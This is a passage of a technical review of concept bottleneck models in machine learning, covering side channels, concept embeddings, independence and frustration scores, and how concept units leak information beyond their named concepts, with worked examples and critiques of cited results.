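Suppose the best classifier in $H$ has an error of 5% and the best in the smaller, interpretable class $H_I$ has an error of 8%. With few examples, estimation error might add 7 points in $H$ and 2 in $H_I$, so the interpretable classifier has the lower error, 10% compared with 12%. With many examples, it might add 1 point in $H$ and 0.3 in $H_I$, so the interpretable classifier has the higher error, 8.3% compared with 6%. If the best classifiers in both classes are equally accurate, the restriction to $H_I$ doesn't reduce accuracy when data are plentiful and may improve it when they are scarce.

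The standard bound on estimation error shrinks like $\sqrt{d/m}$, where $m$ is the number of examples and $d$ is the VC dimension, a measure of how many different labellings a class can produce. The smaller class never has a larger VC dimension, but that does not guarantee a smaller estimation error. When a class contains a nearly perfect classifier, its estimation error can shrink like $d/m$, which is much faster. If only the full class contains such a classifier, it can have the smaller estimation error even when its VC dimension is larger.

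A restriction can also make learning computationally harder. Dziugaite and colleagues take the example of formulas made of three "and" clauses joined by "or", which people can read fairly easily. If a widely held conjecture in complexity theory is true, no efficient algorithm can always learn such a formula and output it in this form. But an efficient algorithm can learn an equivalent, much longer formula. The readable formula exists and is just as accurate, but finding it may be infeasible.

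The analysis covers yes-or-no classification and assumes nobody uses the training data to decide which classifiers are interpretable. It also leaves out the benefit a concept bottleneck gets from its concept labels.

Measured accuracy losses vary, as expected from this analysis. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reviews a comparison on 16 drug-research tasks, in which random forests (averages of many decision trees) were more accurate than the main transparent method by less than 5% on average. It also reviews a study of public-policy problems that found no direct trade-off. Neither study tests a layer of named concepts between an image and a prediction, where accuracy depends most on how complete the concept set is.

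### Side channels

If a concept set is incomplete, one can add more concepts, but someone has to think of and label them. Koh and colleagues suggested another option, a side channel that carries information from the input to the target without passing through the named concepts. The head then computes $g(c, z)$ instead of $g(c)$, where $z$ is a set of extra numbers the network computes from the input. The gap in log loss becomes $I(X;Y \mid C, Z)$, and a large enough side channel can bring it to zero.

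In the example with four species, one extra unit $z$ can raise accuracy from 50% to 100%. If $z$ is 1 for one species in each pair and 0 for the other, then $z$ and "black wings" together identify the species.

But $z$ could also take four values and identify the species by itself. The head could then give "black wings" a weight of zero. Both solutions have zero task loss, and both can predict the wing colour perfectly, so their concept loss and concept accuracy are the same too. The joint loss therefore doesn't favour the solution that uses the concept.

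Koh and colleagues saw a related problem with corrections. If a person changes "black wings" to "brown wings" in the model, the side channel may still carry the original colour, so the correction would not change everything the model computes from wing colour. They suggested penalising the side channel or training it not to duplicate the concepts.

*Quantifying the Accuracy–Interpretability Trade-Off in Concept-Based Sidechannel Models* (Debot and Marra, 2025) shows that many designs fit this pattern. The simplest is a concept residual, which adds unlabeled units alongside the concept units. In some versions, a neural network takes both sets of units as input. In others, a simple head computes a score from the concepts, and the side channel adds a correction to that score. Language models with a concept layer can also use a residual term.

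Rule selectors rely on an opaque network to choose each rule, although their readable rules make them look more transparent. The Concept Memory Reasoner learns a collection of logic rules, such as "black wings and a long beak mean a raven", and its side channel chooses one for each image. A related model, the Deep Concept Reasoner, composes a new rule for each image. Debot and Marra point out that this model could produce the rule "the answer is yes", which does not mention any concept. The opaque network would then have made the whole decision.

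### Concept embeddings

The best-known alternative to a plain residual gives every concept its own vector. Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, compute two vectors for each concept $i$ from the input, $\hat c_i^{+}$ for when the concept is present and $\hat c_i^{-}$ for when it is absent. A small scoring function turns the two vectors into a probability $\hat p_i$ that the concept is present. The head receives the mixture

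$$\hat c_i = \hat p_i\, \hat c_i^{+} + (1 - \hat p_i)\, \hat c_i^{-}$$

The training loss is the same as for a jointly trained bottleneck, with the concept loss applied to the probabilities $\hat p_i$. Suppose that for one photograph the "white wings" vectors are (1, 3) and (0, −1), and the predicted probability is 0.1. The head receives (0.1, −0.6). If a person then says the wings are white, the probability becomes 1 and the head receives (1, 3).

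Both vectors depend on the photograph, so two birds with white wings can have different "white wings" vectors. The vectors can therefore carry information that the yes-or-no concept leaves out. When Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues looked up the nearest neighbours of a bird in the "white wings" space, they mostly found birds of the same species.

The added capacity greatly improved accuracy. In one synthetic task, the target is whether two arrows point the same way, but the concepts record only whether each arrow points the same way as its own reference arrow. These concepts do not determine the target, and embedding-based models beat scalar bottlenecks by up to 45%. On a dataset of celebrity faces, the model had six yes-or-no concepts and 256 classes. The six answers have only 64 combinations, so a bottleneck that used nothing else could predict at most 64 of the classes. The embedding model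 was about 5% more accurate on this dataset than a network of the same size with no concept labels.

Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues compared their design with a hybrid model, a concept bottleneck with enough unlabelled units to match the size of the embeddings. The hybrid was also accurate, but correcting its concepts had little effect on its predictions. Corrections changed the embedding model's predictions much more, partly because of a method called RandInt. During training, RandInt replaces each predicted probability with the true label a quarter of the time, so the head learns from both corrected and predicted concepts.

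They overstate their case when they argue that all information in their model flows through concepts because the concept labels supervise the whole embedding. The labels require each pair of vectors to reveal whether the concept is present, but the vectors can also contain other information. The concept alignment score, which they introduce as a measure of interpretability, groups inputs with similar vectors and checks whether the members of each group share the concept label. A vector that encodes both the concept and the species can therefore still score very well.

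Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues trained an embedding model on 28 of the 112 bird attributes and then used linear classifiers to predict the other 84 from its bottleneck. The classifiers were 94.3% accurate, compared with 91.8% for the hybrid. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues count this in favour of the embeddings' interpretability, but it also means that vectors named after 28 concepts carry information about 84 others. Almudévar and colleagues argue that this may make concept embeddings less interpretable than ordinary bottlenecks. Debot and Marra classify the vectors as a side channel, which fits the evidence better than calling them concepts.

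### Measuring reliance on the side channel

To find out how much a trained model relies on its side channel, Debot and Marra run it in two modes. They write the model as a combination of probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{c,z} p(c \mid x)\, p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid c, z)$$

By default, the model uses $p(z \mid x)$ for the side channel. In bottleneck mode, it replaces this with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every input, which can be the average over the training set or learned. The side channel then carries no information about the particular image, so predictions can differ between images only because of the concepts.

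The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of inputs for which the two modes predict the same target:

$$\text{SIS} = \Pr\big[\,y_{\text{default}}(x) = y_{\text{bottleneck}}(x)\,\big]$$

A score of 100% means that switching off the side channel would not change any prediction. The score also has a direct connection to the ceiling. Let $A$ be the accuracy in default mode and $B$ the accuracy in bottleneck mode. The modes disagree whenever the default mode is right and the bottleneck mode is wrong, which happens for at least a share $A - B$ of the inputs. Therefore

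$$\text{SIS} \le 1 - (A - B)$$

In the example with four species, $B$ is at most 50%, so a model with perfect accuracy has a score of at most 50%. Any accuracy gained from the side channel lowers the highest possible score by the same amount.

A high score is harder to interpret when one answer is much more common than the others. If 90% of images have the answer "no" and the bottleneck mode always outputs "no", an accurate model scores about 90% even if its concepts have no influence. Comparing the score with the share of the most common answer therefore helps.

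Completeness scores do not measure how much a model relies on its side channel. Suppose the concepts contain everything relevant to the target, but the head gives them all zero weight and predicts entirely from one unlabelled side-channel unit. Debot and Marra note that the completeness score is still 1, because the unit holds no information about the target that the concepts lack.

Debot and Marra also use the two modes in training. They add a penalty for the distance $D$ between the two predicted distributions:

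$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\, L_{\text{concept}} + \beta\, D\big(p_{\text{default}}(y),\, p_{\text{bottleneck}}(y)\big)$$

When β is zero, the model can use the side channel freely. As β grows, the side channel has to reduce the task loss by more to be worth using.

Since the score is an average over test inputs, Debot and Marra use Hoeffding's inequality to say how far it might be from the true value. For $n$ test inputs and a margin $\epsilon$, the inequality is

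$$\Pr\big(|\widehat{\text{SIS}} - \text{SIS}| \ge \epsilon\big) \le 2e^{-2n\epsilon^2}$$

Their example mistakenly gives a 95% interval of 58% to 62% for a score of 60% on 1,000 test inputs. Setting the right-hand side to 0.05 gives $\epsilon = \sqrt{\ln 40 / 2000} \approx 0.043$, so the interval is about 55.7% to 64.3%. With a margin of two points, the right-hand side is about 0.90, which guarantees almost nothing. A two-point margin would take about 4,600 test inputs. The error does not affect the definition of the score or their experiments, but a reader who copied the example would be overconfident.

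The experiments used five side-channel designs and two datasets. On about 200,000 celebrity faces, the models predicted whether a person is male, young or attractive from the other labelled attributes, which are not enough for the task. On pairs of handwritten digits, they predicted the sum, and the concepts were the two digits, which fully determine it. To limit leakage, Debot and Marra turned each predicted concept into a yes or no and kept the task loss from changing the concept predictions.

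Models trained only for accuracy had low scores, even on digit sums with a flexible head, where the side channel was unnecessary. With the penalty, the flexible models reached high accuracy on the sums without relying on the side channel. On the faces, making the models independent of the side channel lowered accuracy somewhat, as the ceiling implies, and different values of β gave different trade-offs between accuracy and independence.

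With a linear head on the face data, Debot and Marra's most accurate model trained with the penalty reached 84.75% accuracy, 0.19 percentage points below the most accurate one trained without it. The penalty model's largest weights for predicting "young" belonged to concepts such as "gray hair", whereas many of the largest weights in the model without the penalty belonged to unnamed side-channel units. Both models were selected for accuracy, so the difference may be larger for a model that hardly uses its side channel.

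Two existing methods for making models use their concepts more raised the score less. One randomly switches off the side channel during training, and the other trains the concept part to predict the target by itself before the side channel adds a correction. Both encourage models to use concepts, but neither directly penalises a model for also relying on the side channel.

### When the concepts suffice but the head is too simple

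A model may need a side channel even with a complete concept set. Suppose the target is yes when exactly one of two concepts is present, a function called exclusive or (XOR). The concepts determine the target, so $I(X;Y \mid C) = 0$. But a linear head, which outputs yes when $w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + b$ is positive, cannot get all four cases right:

| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | Target | What the linear head needs |
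|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | no | $b < 0$ |
| 1 | 0 | yes | $w_1 + b > 0$ |
| 0 | 1 | yes | $w_2 + b > 0$ |
| 1 | 1 | no | $w_1 + w_2 + b < 0$ |

Adding the two middle conditions gives $w_1 + w_2 + 2b > 0$. Since $b$ is negative, $w_1 + w_2 + b$ must be positive, which contradicts the last row. The head can get three cases right by predicting yes whenever at least one concept is present. If the four cases are equally common, its best accuracy is 75%.

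A side channel with two units solves the problem. One unit is active when only the first concept is present, and the other when only the second is. The head adds them up and is always correct. The side channel supplies combinations of concepts that the head could not compute, but no new information about the input. By the inequality above, the model's independence score is at most 75%.

Debot and Marra found the same pattern with digit sums. Models with a linear head were either accurate but dependent on the side channel, or independent of it but very inaccurate. The Concept Memory Reasoner should have been able to avoid this tradeoff with enough rules, but it failed to learn suitable ones. When Debot and Marra gave it rules from a decision tree, it became nearly perfect in both accuracy and independence.

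People often choose a linear head because its weights are easy to read. If the task is not linear in the concepts, a linear head pushes part of the decision into units that nobody can read. The choice of head also affects how to interpret the gains from concept embeddings. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues report a clear advantage for embeddings on an XOR task, but the concept set there is complete, so a more flexible head could have solved the task without them.

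### Concept frustration

A low independence score shows that a model uses something besides its concepts, but not what the concept set is missing. In *Concept frustration*, Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) look for a particular sign of a missing concept, a hidden factor that relates to the known concepts in seemingly contradictory ways. One of their examples is sarcasm in news headlines. Positive and negative sentiment usually oppose each other, but emotional intensity rises with both, since strongly positive and strongly negative headlines are both intense. Someone who knew only the two sentiment concepts would not expect anything to rise with both.

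The test compares directions in the activations of a large pre-trained network. A concept bottleneck trained on these activations gives one direction $q_i$ for each known concept. A sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rebuild the activations from a small number of active features, gives one direction $d_j$ for each feature. These features have no names, and one of them may correspond to the missing concept.

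An ordinary cosine similarity between two directions would count differences that have no bearing on the task. Parisini and colleagues therefore train a separate black-box classifier to predict the target and record which changes in the activations $a$ affect its prediction. If $p(a)$ is its predicted probability of "yes" and $g(a)$ is the gradient of its score before conversion to a probability, they average

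$$\bar F = \text{average of } p(a)\,\big(1 - p(a)\big)\, g(a)\,g(a)^{T}$$

over inputs for which the classifier is undecided. The similarity of two directions $u$ and $v$ is then

$$s(u,v) = \frac{u^{T}\bar F v}{\sqrt{u^{T}\bar F u}\,\sqrt{v^{T}\bar F v}}$$

Two known concepts and an unnamed feature are in conflict, or frustrated, if

$$\text{sign}\, s(q_1, q_2) \ne \text{sign}\big(s(q_1, d_j)\, s(q_2, d_j)\big)$$

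For example, suppose the known concepts have a similarity of −0.3, while the feature has similarities of 0.6 and 0.5 to them. The product of the feature's similarities, 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, is positive, but the similarity between the known concepts is negative, so the three are frustrated. The frustration of a pair of concepts is the largest such product, in absolute value, among all conflicting features. Here it would be 0.3 if no other feature conflicted more strongly. The term comes from physics, where three magnetic spins are frustrated if no arrangement satisfies all their pairwise interactions at once. A frustrated set of concepts is still logically possible and conflicts only with what a person might expect from the known pair.

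Parisini and colleagues also derive an accuracy ceiling for a simple model in which concepts and noise follow normal distributions and the target is yes when their weighted sum is positive:

$$\text{best accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{\pi}\arctan\sqrt{\frac{S}{N}}$$

Here $S$ is the variance of the part of the sum that the known concepts can predict, and $N$ is the variance of the rest. Suppose there is one known concept, with variance 1, and one hidden concept, both with weight 1, and $N = 1$. If the two concepts are independent, $S = 1$ and the ceiling is 75%. If the hidden concept rises by 0.5 on average when the known one rises by 1, $S = 1.5^2$ and the ceiling is about 81%. If it falls by 0.5 on average instead, it partly cancels the known concept, so $S = 0.5^2$ and the ceiling is about 65%.

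In 600 synthetic datasets, concept bottlenecks were less accurate when the hidden concepts conflicted with the known ones than when they agreed with them or were independent. Black-box accuracy did not differ significantly between conflict and agreement (p = 0.13), so the task had not become harder. The formula does not imply that frustration always lowers the bottleneck's maximum accuracy, because reversing the hidden concept's weight makes effects that previously cancelled reinforce each other, without changing any of the correlations.

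The frustration score was also higher in the synthetic datasets with conflict, while a version based on ordinary cosine similarity did not reliably detect the conflict. This result is hard to interpret because an ideal classifier would give a score of zero with or without conflict. In these datasets, the ideal classifier's gradient points in the same direction everywhere, so the matrix $\bar F$ registers only that direction, every similarity is +1 or −1, and the two signs in the definition always match. The differences that Parisini and colleagues measured must therefore come from ways in which their trained classifiers departed from the ideal.

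The tests on real data avoid this problem, since nothing there forces the gradient to have one direction. For sarcasm, Parisini and colleagues used 28,000 headlines and the three sentiment concepts. For images, they separated gulls from terns with the concepts "white upperparts", "gull-like shape" and "solid wing pattern". In each task, they trained one bottleneck on the first two concepts and another on all three. The frustration between the first two concepts was lower in the bottleneck that included the third, with p = 0.0488 in both tasks.

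This evidence is weak because each comparison used ten-fold cross-validation, in which the ten models share most of their training data, and the p-values are only just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Parisini and colleagues also chose concepts they already knew to be in conflict. Their results suggest that the score can respond when a known missing concept is added, but the researchers did not use the score to discover an unknown one. Even if the score pointed to the right feature, a person would still have to work out what the feature means and label it before a bottleneck could use it as a concept.

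## Concept units that carry more than their concept

Suppose a concept bottleneck has a unit for "black wings" whose output is 0.90 for every raven and 0.95 for every crow. Both outputs count as "yes", so a person who inspects the model sees two black-winged birds, and the concept accuracy is perfect. But the next layer receives the exact numbers and can separate the species with a threshold of 0.925. Information that a unit carries beyond the concept it is named for is called leakage.

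Leakage can mislead the people who rely on a model. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the concepts covers this. If the "tumour grade" unit also encodes signs of spread, a doctor who reads its output as simply the tumour's grade will misunderstand the recommendation.

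### Why the concept loss allows leakage

The concept loss measures how well a unit predicts its concept, but it does not penalize the unit for carrying other information. In Almudévar and colleagues' statistical terms, training makes the unit a sufficient statistic for the concept, which means it holds everything needed to predict the concept. The unit need not be a minimal sufficient statistic, which would hold no other information. If another function predicts the concept from the unit, the unit could in principle encode the whole image without raising the concept loss.

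When the unit's output is itself the predicted probability, as with the ravens and crows, cross-entropy is only slightly lower at 0.95 than at 0.90. The concept loss is −ln 0.90 = 0.105 for a raven and −ln 0.95 = 0.051 for a crow. If the two species are equally common, raising the output for ravens to 0.95 would lower the average concept loss by 0.027. At λ = 0.01, the value Koh and colleagues used for birds, that would lower the joint loss by 0.00027. Separating the two species can lower the task loss by up to ln 2 = 0.69, which is about 2,500 times as much, and still about 25 times as much at λ = 1. Joint training therefore rewards leakage whenever the named concepts omit information needed for the task.

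If the concept loss reached zero, every output would equal its label and could not leak extra information. Encoders do not reach zero loss on real images, and the remaining variation in their outputs can carry that information.

### Experiments on x-rays and digits

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, looked for leakage by limiting each model's bottleneck to one of the ten concepts. They used the same knee x-rays and λ as Koh and colleagues. For comparison, an "oracle" predicted the grade from the radiologists' true score for the model's one concept.

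Averaged over the ten concepts, the oracle's error was 0.69 and the single-concept joint models' error was 0.47. A joint model with all ten concepts had an error of 0.42, so one unit did nearly as well as ten. The effect is clearest for the tenth concept. Its true score was among the least useful, with an error of 0.80, yet the joint model with a unit for that concept had the lowest error of the single-concept models, 0.44. Most of the information that unit carried about the grade cannot have come from the concept.

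Sequential and independent training gave average errors of 0.64 and 0.68, much closer to the oracle. Margeloiu and colleagues concluded that independent training may be the only scheme that works as intended. They explained that training without the task loss does not reward the encoder for encoding the target.

However, an encoder can leak even when training does not reward leakage. In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a sequential model to tell odd from even handwritten digits. Its two concepts were "is a 4" and "is a 5", and they removed every 4 and 5 from the training and test images. Every remaining image was therefore labeled "no" for both concepts. Half of the digits were odd, so a model that used only the concepts would be right 50% of the time, but the trained model was right 69% of the time.

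The two units' outputs still varied between images because a "no" can be more or less confident. For example, the "4" unit gives a less confident "no" to a digit that looks somewhat like a 4 than to one that looks nothing like it. The unit's output correlated at −0.72 with an image's position along the direction in which the digit images vary most, and that position alone predicts odd or even with 86% accuracy. The encoder never received the odd-or-even labels, but it preserved some of the images' structure, which the second network learned to use.

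The concepts need not even mean anything. In another experiment with the digits 0, 1, 6 and 7, Mahinpei and colleagues divided the images by random planes in pixel space and used "which side of the plane" as the concepts. They then predicted odd or even in two ways, from the true yes-or-no answers and from an encoder's graded predictions of those answers:

| Number of random concepts | Accuracy from yes-or-no answers | Accuracy from graded predictions |
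|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 2 | 65.3% | 71.6% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

The gap between the columns is due to leakage. Leakage does not explain the accuracy in the first column, which uses only the concepts' true values. Even there, a hundred meaningless questions can support 78% accuracy, so high task accuracy is weak evidence that a concept set is relevant.

The amount of leakage also depends on parts of the network's design unrelated to the concepts. On a small artificial task, a sequential model was 95.9% accurate when its concept units gave unbounded scores and 89.5% accurate when a sigmoid function squeezed them between 0 and 1. The true concept labels alone allowed only 74.5% accuracy. This makes it more likely that leakage helped Koh and colleagues' bird model reach higher accuracy with raw scores.

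Adding a spare unit for the missing information does not reliably help. Mahinpei and colleagues generated data from three independent numbers, and the target was whether at least two of them were positive. They gave a joint model concept labels for only the first two numbers. The true values of those two concepts allow at most 75% accuracy, because they determine the answer only when they agree, which is half the time, and a guess is right half the time otherwise. The paper gives this limit as about 83%, which is too high. The joint model was over 90% accurate when λ was 0.1 or less.

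To find the source, the researchers tried to predict the sign of the third number from each unit. They scored the predictions by AUC, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect separation. Each named unit scored about 0.75, although the three numbers are independent. With an unlabelled third unit added, the named units still scored 0.68 and 0.69. The unlabelled unit's score varied too much between runs (0.4 ± 0.4) for it to be relied on to hold the missing concept.

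Mahinpei and colleagues found leakage in concept whitening too. They trained a whitened network on the digits 1 to 6 and could predict each of three concepts from any of the axes they tested, including axes assigned to other concepts. Whitening removes correlation, but uncorrelated quantities can still depend on each other. For example, if $x$ is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1, then $x$ and $x^2$ are uncorrelated even though $x$ determines $x^2$.

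### Two measures of leakage

Concept accuracy cannot detect leakage, as the ravens and crows show, so researchers have proposed separate measures. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, ask how much the predicted concepts $\hat c$ reveal about the target to someone who already knows the true concepts $c$:

$$I(y;\hat c \mid c) = H(y \mid c) - H(y \mid \hat c, c)$$

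The two terms are estimated by training two classifiers, one that receives only $c$ and one that receives both $c$ and $\hat c$. The difference between their log losses is the estimate.

Parisini and colleagues score each unit separately. Their concepts-task leakage score compares how much the unit reveals about the target with how much the true concept reveals:

$$\text{CTL}_i = \max\left(0,\; \frac{I(\hat c_i; y) - I(c_i; y)}{H(y)}\right)$$

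A second score, for interconcept leakage, does the same for pairs of concepts. It is positive when two units share more information than the two true concepts do.

If a "black wings" unit outputs 0.95, 0.90, 0.10 and 0.05 for four equally likely species, of which the first two have black wings, its output identifies the species. The true concept leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species, and the unit's output removes it, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure is 1 bit. The output gives two bits of information about the species and the true concept gives one, so Parisini and colleagues' score is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5.

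If a second concept, "long beak", separates the species within each pair, the concept set is complete. Nothing can then add to what the true concepts reveal about the species, so Makonnen and colleagues' measure falls to zero. The "black wings" unit still reveals the species, and its CTL score is still 0.5. Makonnen and colleagues' measure therefore misses leakage in complete concept sets. The CTL score misses a different error because it subtracts total amounts of information. If the "black wings" unit tracked beak length instead of wing colour, it would reveal one bit about the species, the same amount as its true concept, and would score zero. Concept accuracy would detect this error.

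The two measures are not equally well supported. Makonnen and colleagues used only synthetic data, and in most tests they constructed the "predicted" concepts themselves to control how much information leaked. Their estimates usually rose and fell with the true amount of leakage, but depended heavily on the choice of classifier. XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, was the most reliable. Random forests often gave negative estimates, although true mutual information cannot be negative.

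Parisini and colleagues tested their scores on trained models in eight settings, including the bird photographs and a set of skin-lesion images. As a benchmark, they measured how much less accurate a model's head was, when given true concepts, than a head trained on true concepts. The correlation between CTL and this gap ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 and was statistically significant in every setting. For the Oracle Impurity Score, an older measure that trains a small network to predict each concept from every other concept's unit, the correlation ranged from −0.06 to 0.82.

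In one comparison by Parisini and colleagues, two models of a synthetic image dataset both had 100% concept accuracy and 100% task accuracy, but different values of λ. When their heads were given the true concepts, the model with λ = 0.1 lost no task accuracy, while the model with λ = 0.01 lost 67 percentage points. Raising λ lowered the leakage scores only to a minimum above zero, and training often went wrong when λ was about 10 or more. Leakage was also higher in most of the models with an incomplete concept set or a head too simple for the task.

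Makonnen and colleagues say only in passing that concept embeddings make leakage more likely. Parisini and colleagues examined these embeddings in detail but could not use their own scores, because estimates of mutual information change with the number of dimensions and a true concept has only one. Instead, they measured how much information the embeddings contained about the target, without subtracting the information in the true concepts. The results can be used to rank models, but they mix leakage with information that belongs to the concept.

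Across the models tested, task accuracy rose with the amount of information the vectors carried about the target, but not with concept accuracy. Stronger concept supervision also made each vector more informative about the other concepts, whereas it reduced leakage in ordinary bottlenecks. RandInt, which inserts true labels during training, may also make the vector that matches the true label more informative about the target than the other vector of the pair, a difference found on two of five datasets. Correcting a concept could then give the head extra information about the target, beyond the corrected concept itself.

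### Yes-or-no concepts that depend on each other

The simplest remedy, called a hard concept bottleneck, is to round each predicted concept to 0 or 1 before the head receives it. The ravens and crows then both give 1, so the head cannot separate them. Rounding alone is not enough under joint training, because the task loss can still influence which images get a 1. Independent training prevents this, so Parisini and colleagues treat independently trained models with rounded concepts as free of leakage by construction.

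Rounding lowers accuracy, partly because it also discards legitimate uncertainty about whether a concept is present. Predictions of 0.51 and 0.99 both become "yes". On the bird task, *Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models* (Galliamov, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) reports 70.8% accuracy for a joint model with graded concepts and 64.4% for an independent one with yes-or-no concepts.

Standard bottlenecks also predict each concept separately. Suppose a photograph leaves it unclear whether a bird is black or brown. The model might give "black wings" and "black tail" a probability of 0.5 each. Treated as independent, these imply a 50% chance that only one of the two is black, although in most species wings and tail match. In 2022, Havasi and colleagues proposed an autoregressive model that predicts yes-or-no concepts one after another, each with the earlier answers as additional input:

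$$p(c \mid x) = \prod_{j} p(c_j \mid x, c_1, \dots, c_{j-1})$$

Once the model predicts "black wings", it can assign a higher probability to "black tail". In Galliamov and colleagues' comparison, this model was 76.1% accurate on the birds, well above both models without dependence between concepts.

Predicting concepts one at a time is slow. Stochastic concept bottleneck models, which Vandenhirtz and colleagues introduced in 2024, predict all the concepts at once. Makonnen and colleagues describe the method as learning a logit-normal distribution over the concepts. The model draws the concepts' raw scores together from a normal distribution in which scores can be correlated, then converts each score to a probability. For example, a high score for black wings tends to come with a high score for a black tail.

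### Penalising the extra information

Rounding blocks leakage at the entrance to the head. Almudévar and colleagues instead train each unit not to hold the extra information at all. Their Minimal Concept Bottleneck Model adds a third term to the usual two. Written as a loss, the objective is

$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \beta \sum_j L_{\text{concept},j} + \gamma \sum_j D_{KL}\big(p(z_j \mid x)\,\|\,q(z_j \mid c_j)\big)$$

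Here $z_j$ is the unit for concept $j$. The encoder computes an output $f_j(x)$ from the image and adds random noise, so $p(z_j \mid x)$ is a normal distribution around $f_j(x)$. $q(z_j \mid c_j)$ depends only on the concept label and is a normal distribution around a fixed target $t_j$, which is 3 if the concept is present and −3 if it is absent. The third term is at least $I(Z_j;X \mid C_j)$, the information the unit holds about the image beyond its concept, so the unit does not leak if the term is zero.

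For two normal distributions with variances $\sigma_x^2$ and $\sigma_q^2$, the divergence is

$$D_{KL} = \frac{1}{2}\left[\frac{\sigma_x^2}{\sigma_q^2} + \frac{(f_j(x) - t_j)^2}{\sigma_q^2} - 1 + \ln\frac{\sigma_q^2}{\sigma_x^2}\right]$$

Almudévar and colleagues set both variances to 1. The first term then cancels the −1, the logarithm is zero, and the penalty is half the squared distance between the unit's output and its target:

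$$D_{KL} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(f_j(x) - t_j\big)^2$$

If the concept is present and the output is 5, the penalty is (5 − 3)²/2 = 2 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If a sigmoid turned the score into a probability, cross-entropy would be lower at 5 than at 3, because a higher score means a more confident "yes". The penalty instead penalizes scores both above and below 3, so all black-winged birds should end up near 3. The raw scores behind the probabilities 0.90 and 0.95 are 2.20 and 2.94, with penalties of 0.32 and 0.002 nats. Noise with a standard deviation of 1 also helps, because it blurs the 0.75 gap between these scores so much that the head could tell ravens from crows only about 65% of the time.

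For their experiments, Almudévar and colleagues deliberately withheld some information from the concepts. In MPI3D and Shapes3D, two sets of synthetic pictures, the target is an object's shape, and the concepts alone do not determine it. The other datasets are CIFAR-10 (small everyday photographs), the birds with only some of their attributes, and AwA2 (photographs of animals). Task accuracy was as follows:

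| Dataset | Ordinary bottleneck | Autoregressive | Stochastic | Minimal, weak penalty | Minimal, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 99.9% | 24.2% | 24.2% | 92.7% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 100.0% | 29.7% | 29.7% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 73.8% | 68.9% | 62.3% | 72.4% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 77.6% | 75.5% | 73.5% | 78.3% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 91.1% | 89.9% | 91.8% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

On the synthetic pictures, three ways of blocking leakage all lower accuracy to between 24% and 30%. That is probably close to the accuracy the concepts alone can support, so most of the ordinary bottleneck's near-perfect accuracy there must come from leakage. On the photographs, blocking leakage lowers accuracy much less, and sometimes not at all.

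Almudévar and colleagues also measured how much of the uncertainty about the withheld factors the units removed, beyond what the true concepts explain. On MPI3D, the units removed 28.1% in the ordinary bottleneck, 43.2% in concept embeddings and none in the minimal model with a strong penalty. The autoregressive model's units removed 28.2%, because rounding happens after them. This extra information matters to anyone interpreting the units themselves, but the model's head receives only the rounded answers.

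A small average leak can be enough to decide the target, so it can matter as much for the prediction as a large one. With the weak penalty on Shapes3D, the units removed only 2.5% of the uncertainty about the withheld factors, but the model was still 100% accurate.

On CIFAR-10, even the strong penalty barely reduced leakage, from 18.5% to 17.6%. Almudévar and colleagues suggest that the encoder's capacity limits how much information the penalty can remove from varied images. The encoder's uncertainty about the concepts is another likely reason. If an image shows a concept with probability $p$, the output that minimises the average penalty is $3p - 3(1-p) = 3(2p - 1)$. An encoder that is 90% sure of black wings for ravens and 95% sure for crows would therefore output 2.4 and 2.7, so its outputs would again differ between the species, though by less than the noise. Every model in the comparison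 predicted only about 85% of the CIFAR-10 concept labels correctly, so there was considerable uncertainty that could carry information. On the birds, where concept accuracy was about 96%, the strong penalty reduced leakage from 3.8% to 2.4%.

Galliamov and colleagues penalise a different quantity. Their objective, which training maximises, is

$$I(Z;C) + I(C;Y) - \beta\, I(X;C)$$

Here $Z$ is the layer before the concepts and $C$ stands for the predicted concepts. The last term penalises everything that the predicted concepts reveal about the image. If the image determines the true concepts, $C^*$, this information splits into two parts:

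$$I(X;C) = I(C^*;C) + I(X;C \mid C^*)$$

The first part is what a concept unit should hold, and the second is leakage. The penalty therefore discourages leakage but also works against the concept loss, whereas the minimal model penalizes only the leakage, separately for each unit.

Galliamov and colleagues tested two versions of the penalty, which approximate the mutual information in different ways. On the bird dataset, both versions raised the accuracy of all seven models. The joint model with graded concepts rose from 70.8% to 72.7% with one version and 72.6% with the other, and the autoregressive model rose from 76.1% to 77.7% and 77.4%. On aPY, a dataset of everyday objects, the joint model gained more, rising from 79.7% to 85.0% and 86.0%. On AwA2, however, the autoregressive model fell from 88.4% to 87.6% and 87.9%, and the independent yes-or-no model also lost accuracy with both versions.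 These losses contradict the abstract's claim of consistent gains.

An information penalty can raise accuracy on the birds without contradicting Almudévar and colleagues' results. The full set of majority labels identifies every species, so high accuracy does not require leakage.

Galliamov and colleagues measured leakage with the Oracle Impurity Score, where lower is better. Both versions reduced the joint bird model's score from 4.7 to 2.0. But the independent model with yes-or-no concepts, which should not leak at all, scored 3.8. Parisini and colleagues had already observed that this score stays above zero for such models. Since a joint model with graded concepts can score lower than a model that should not leak, theOIS results cannot establish how much of the drop came from reduced leakage.

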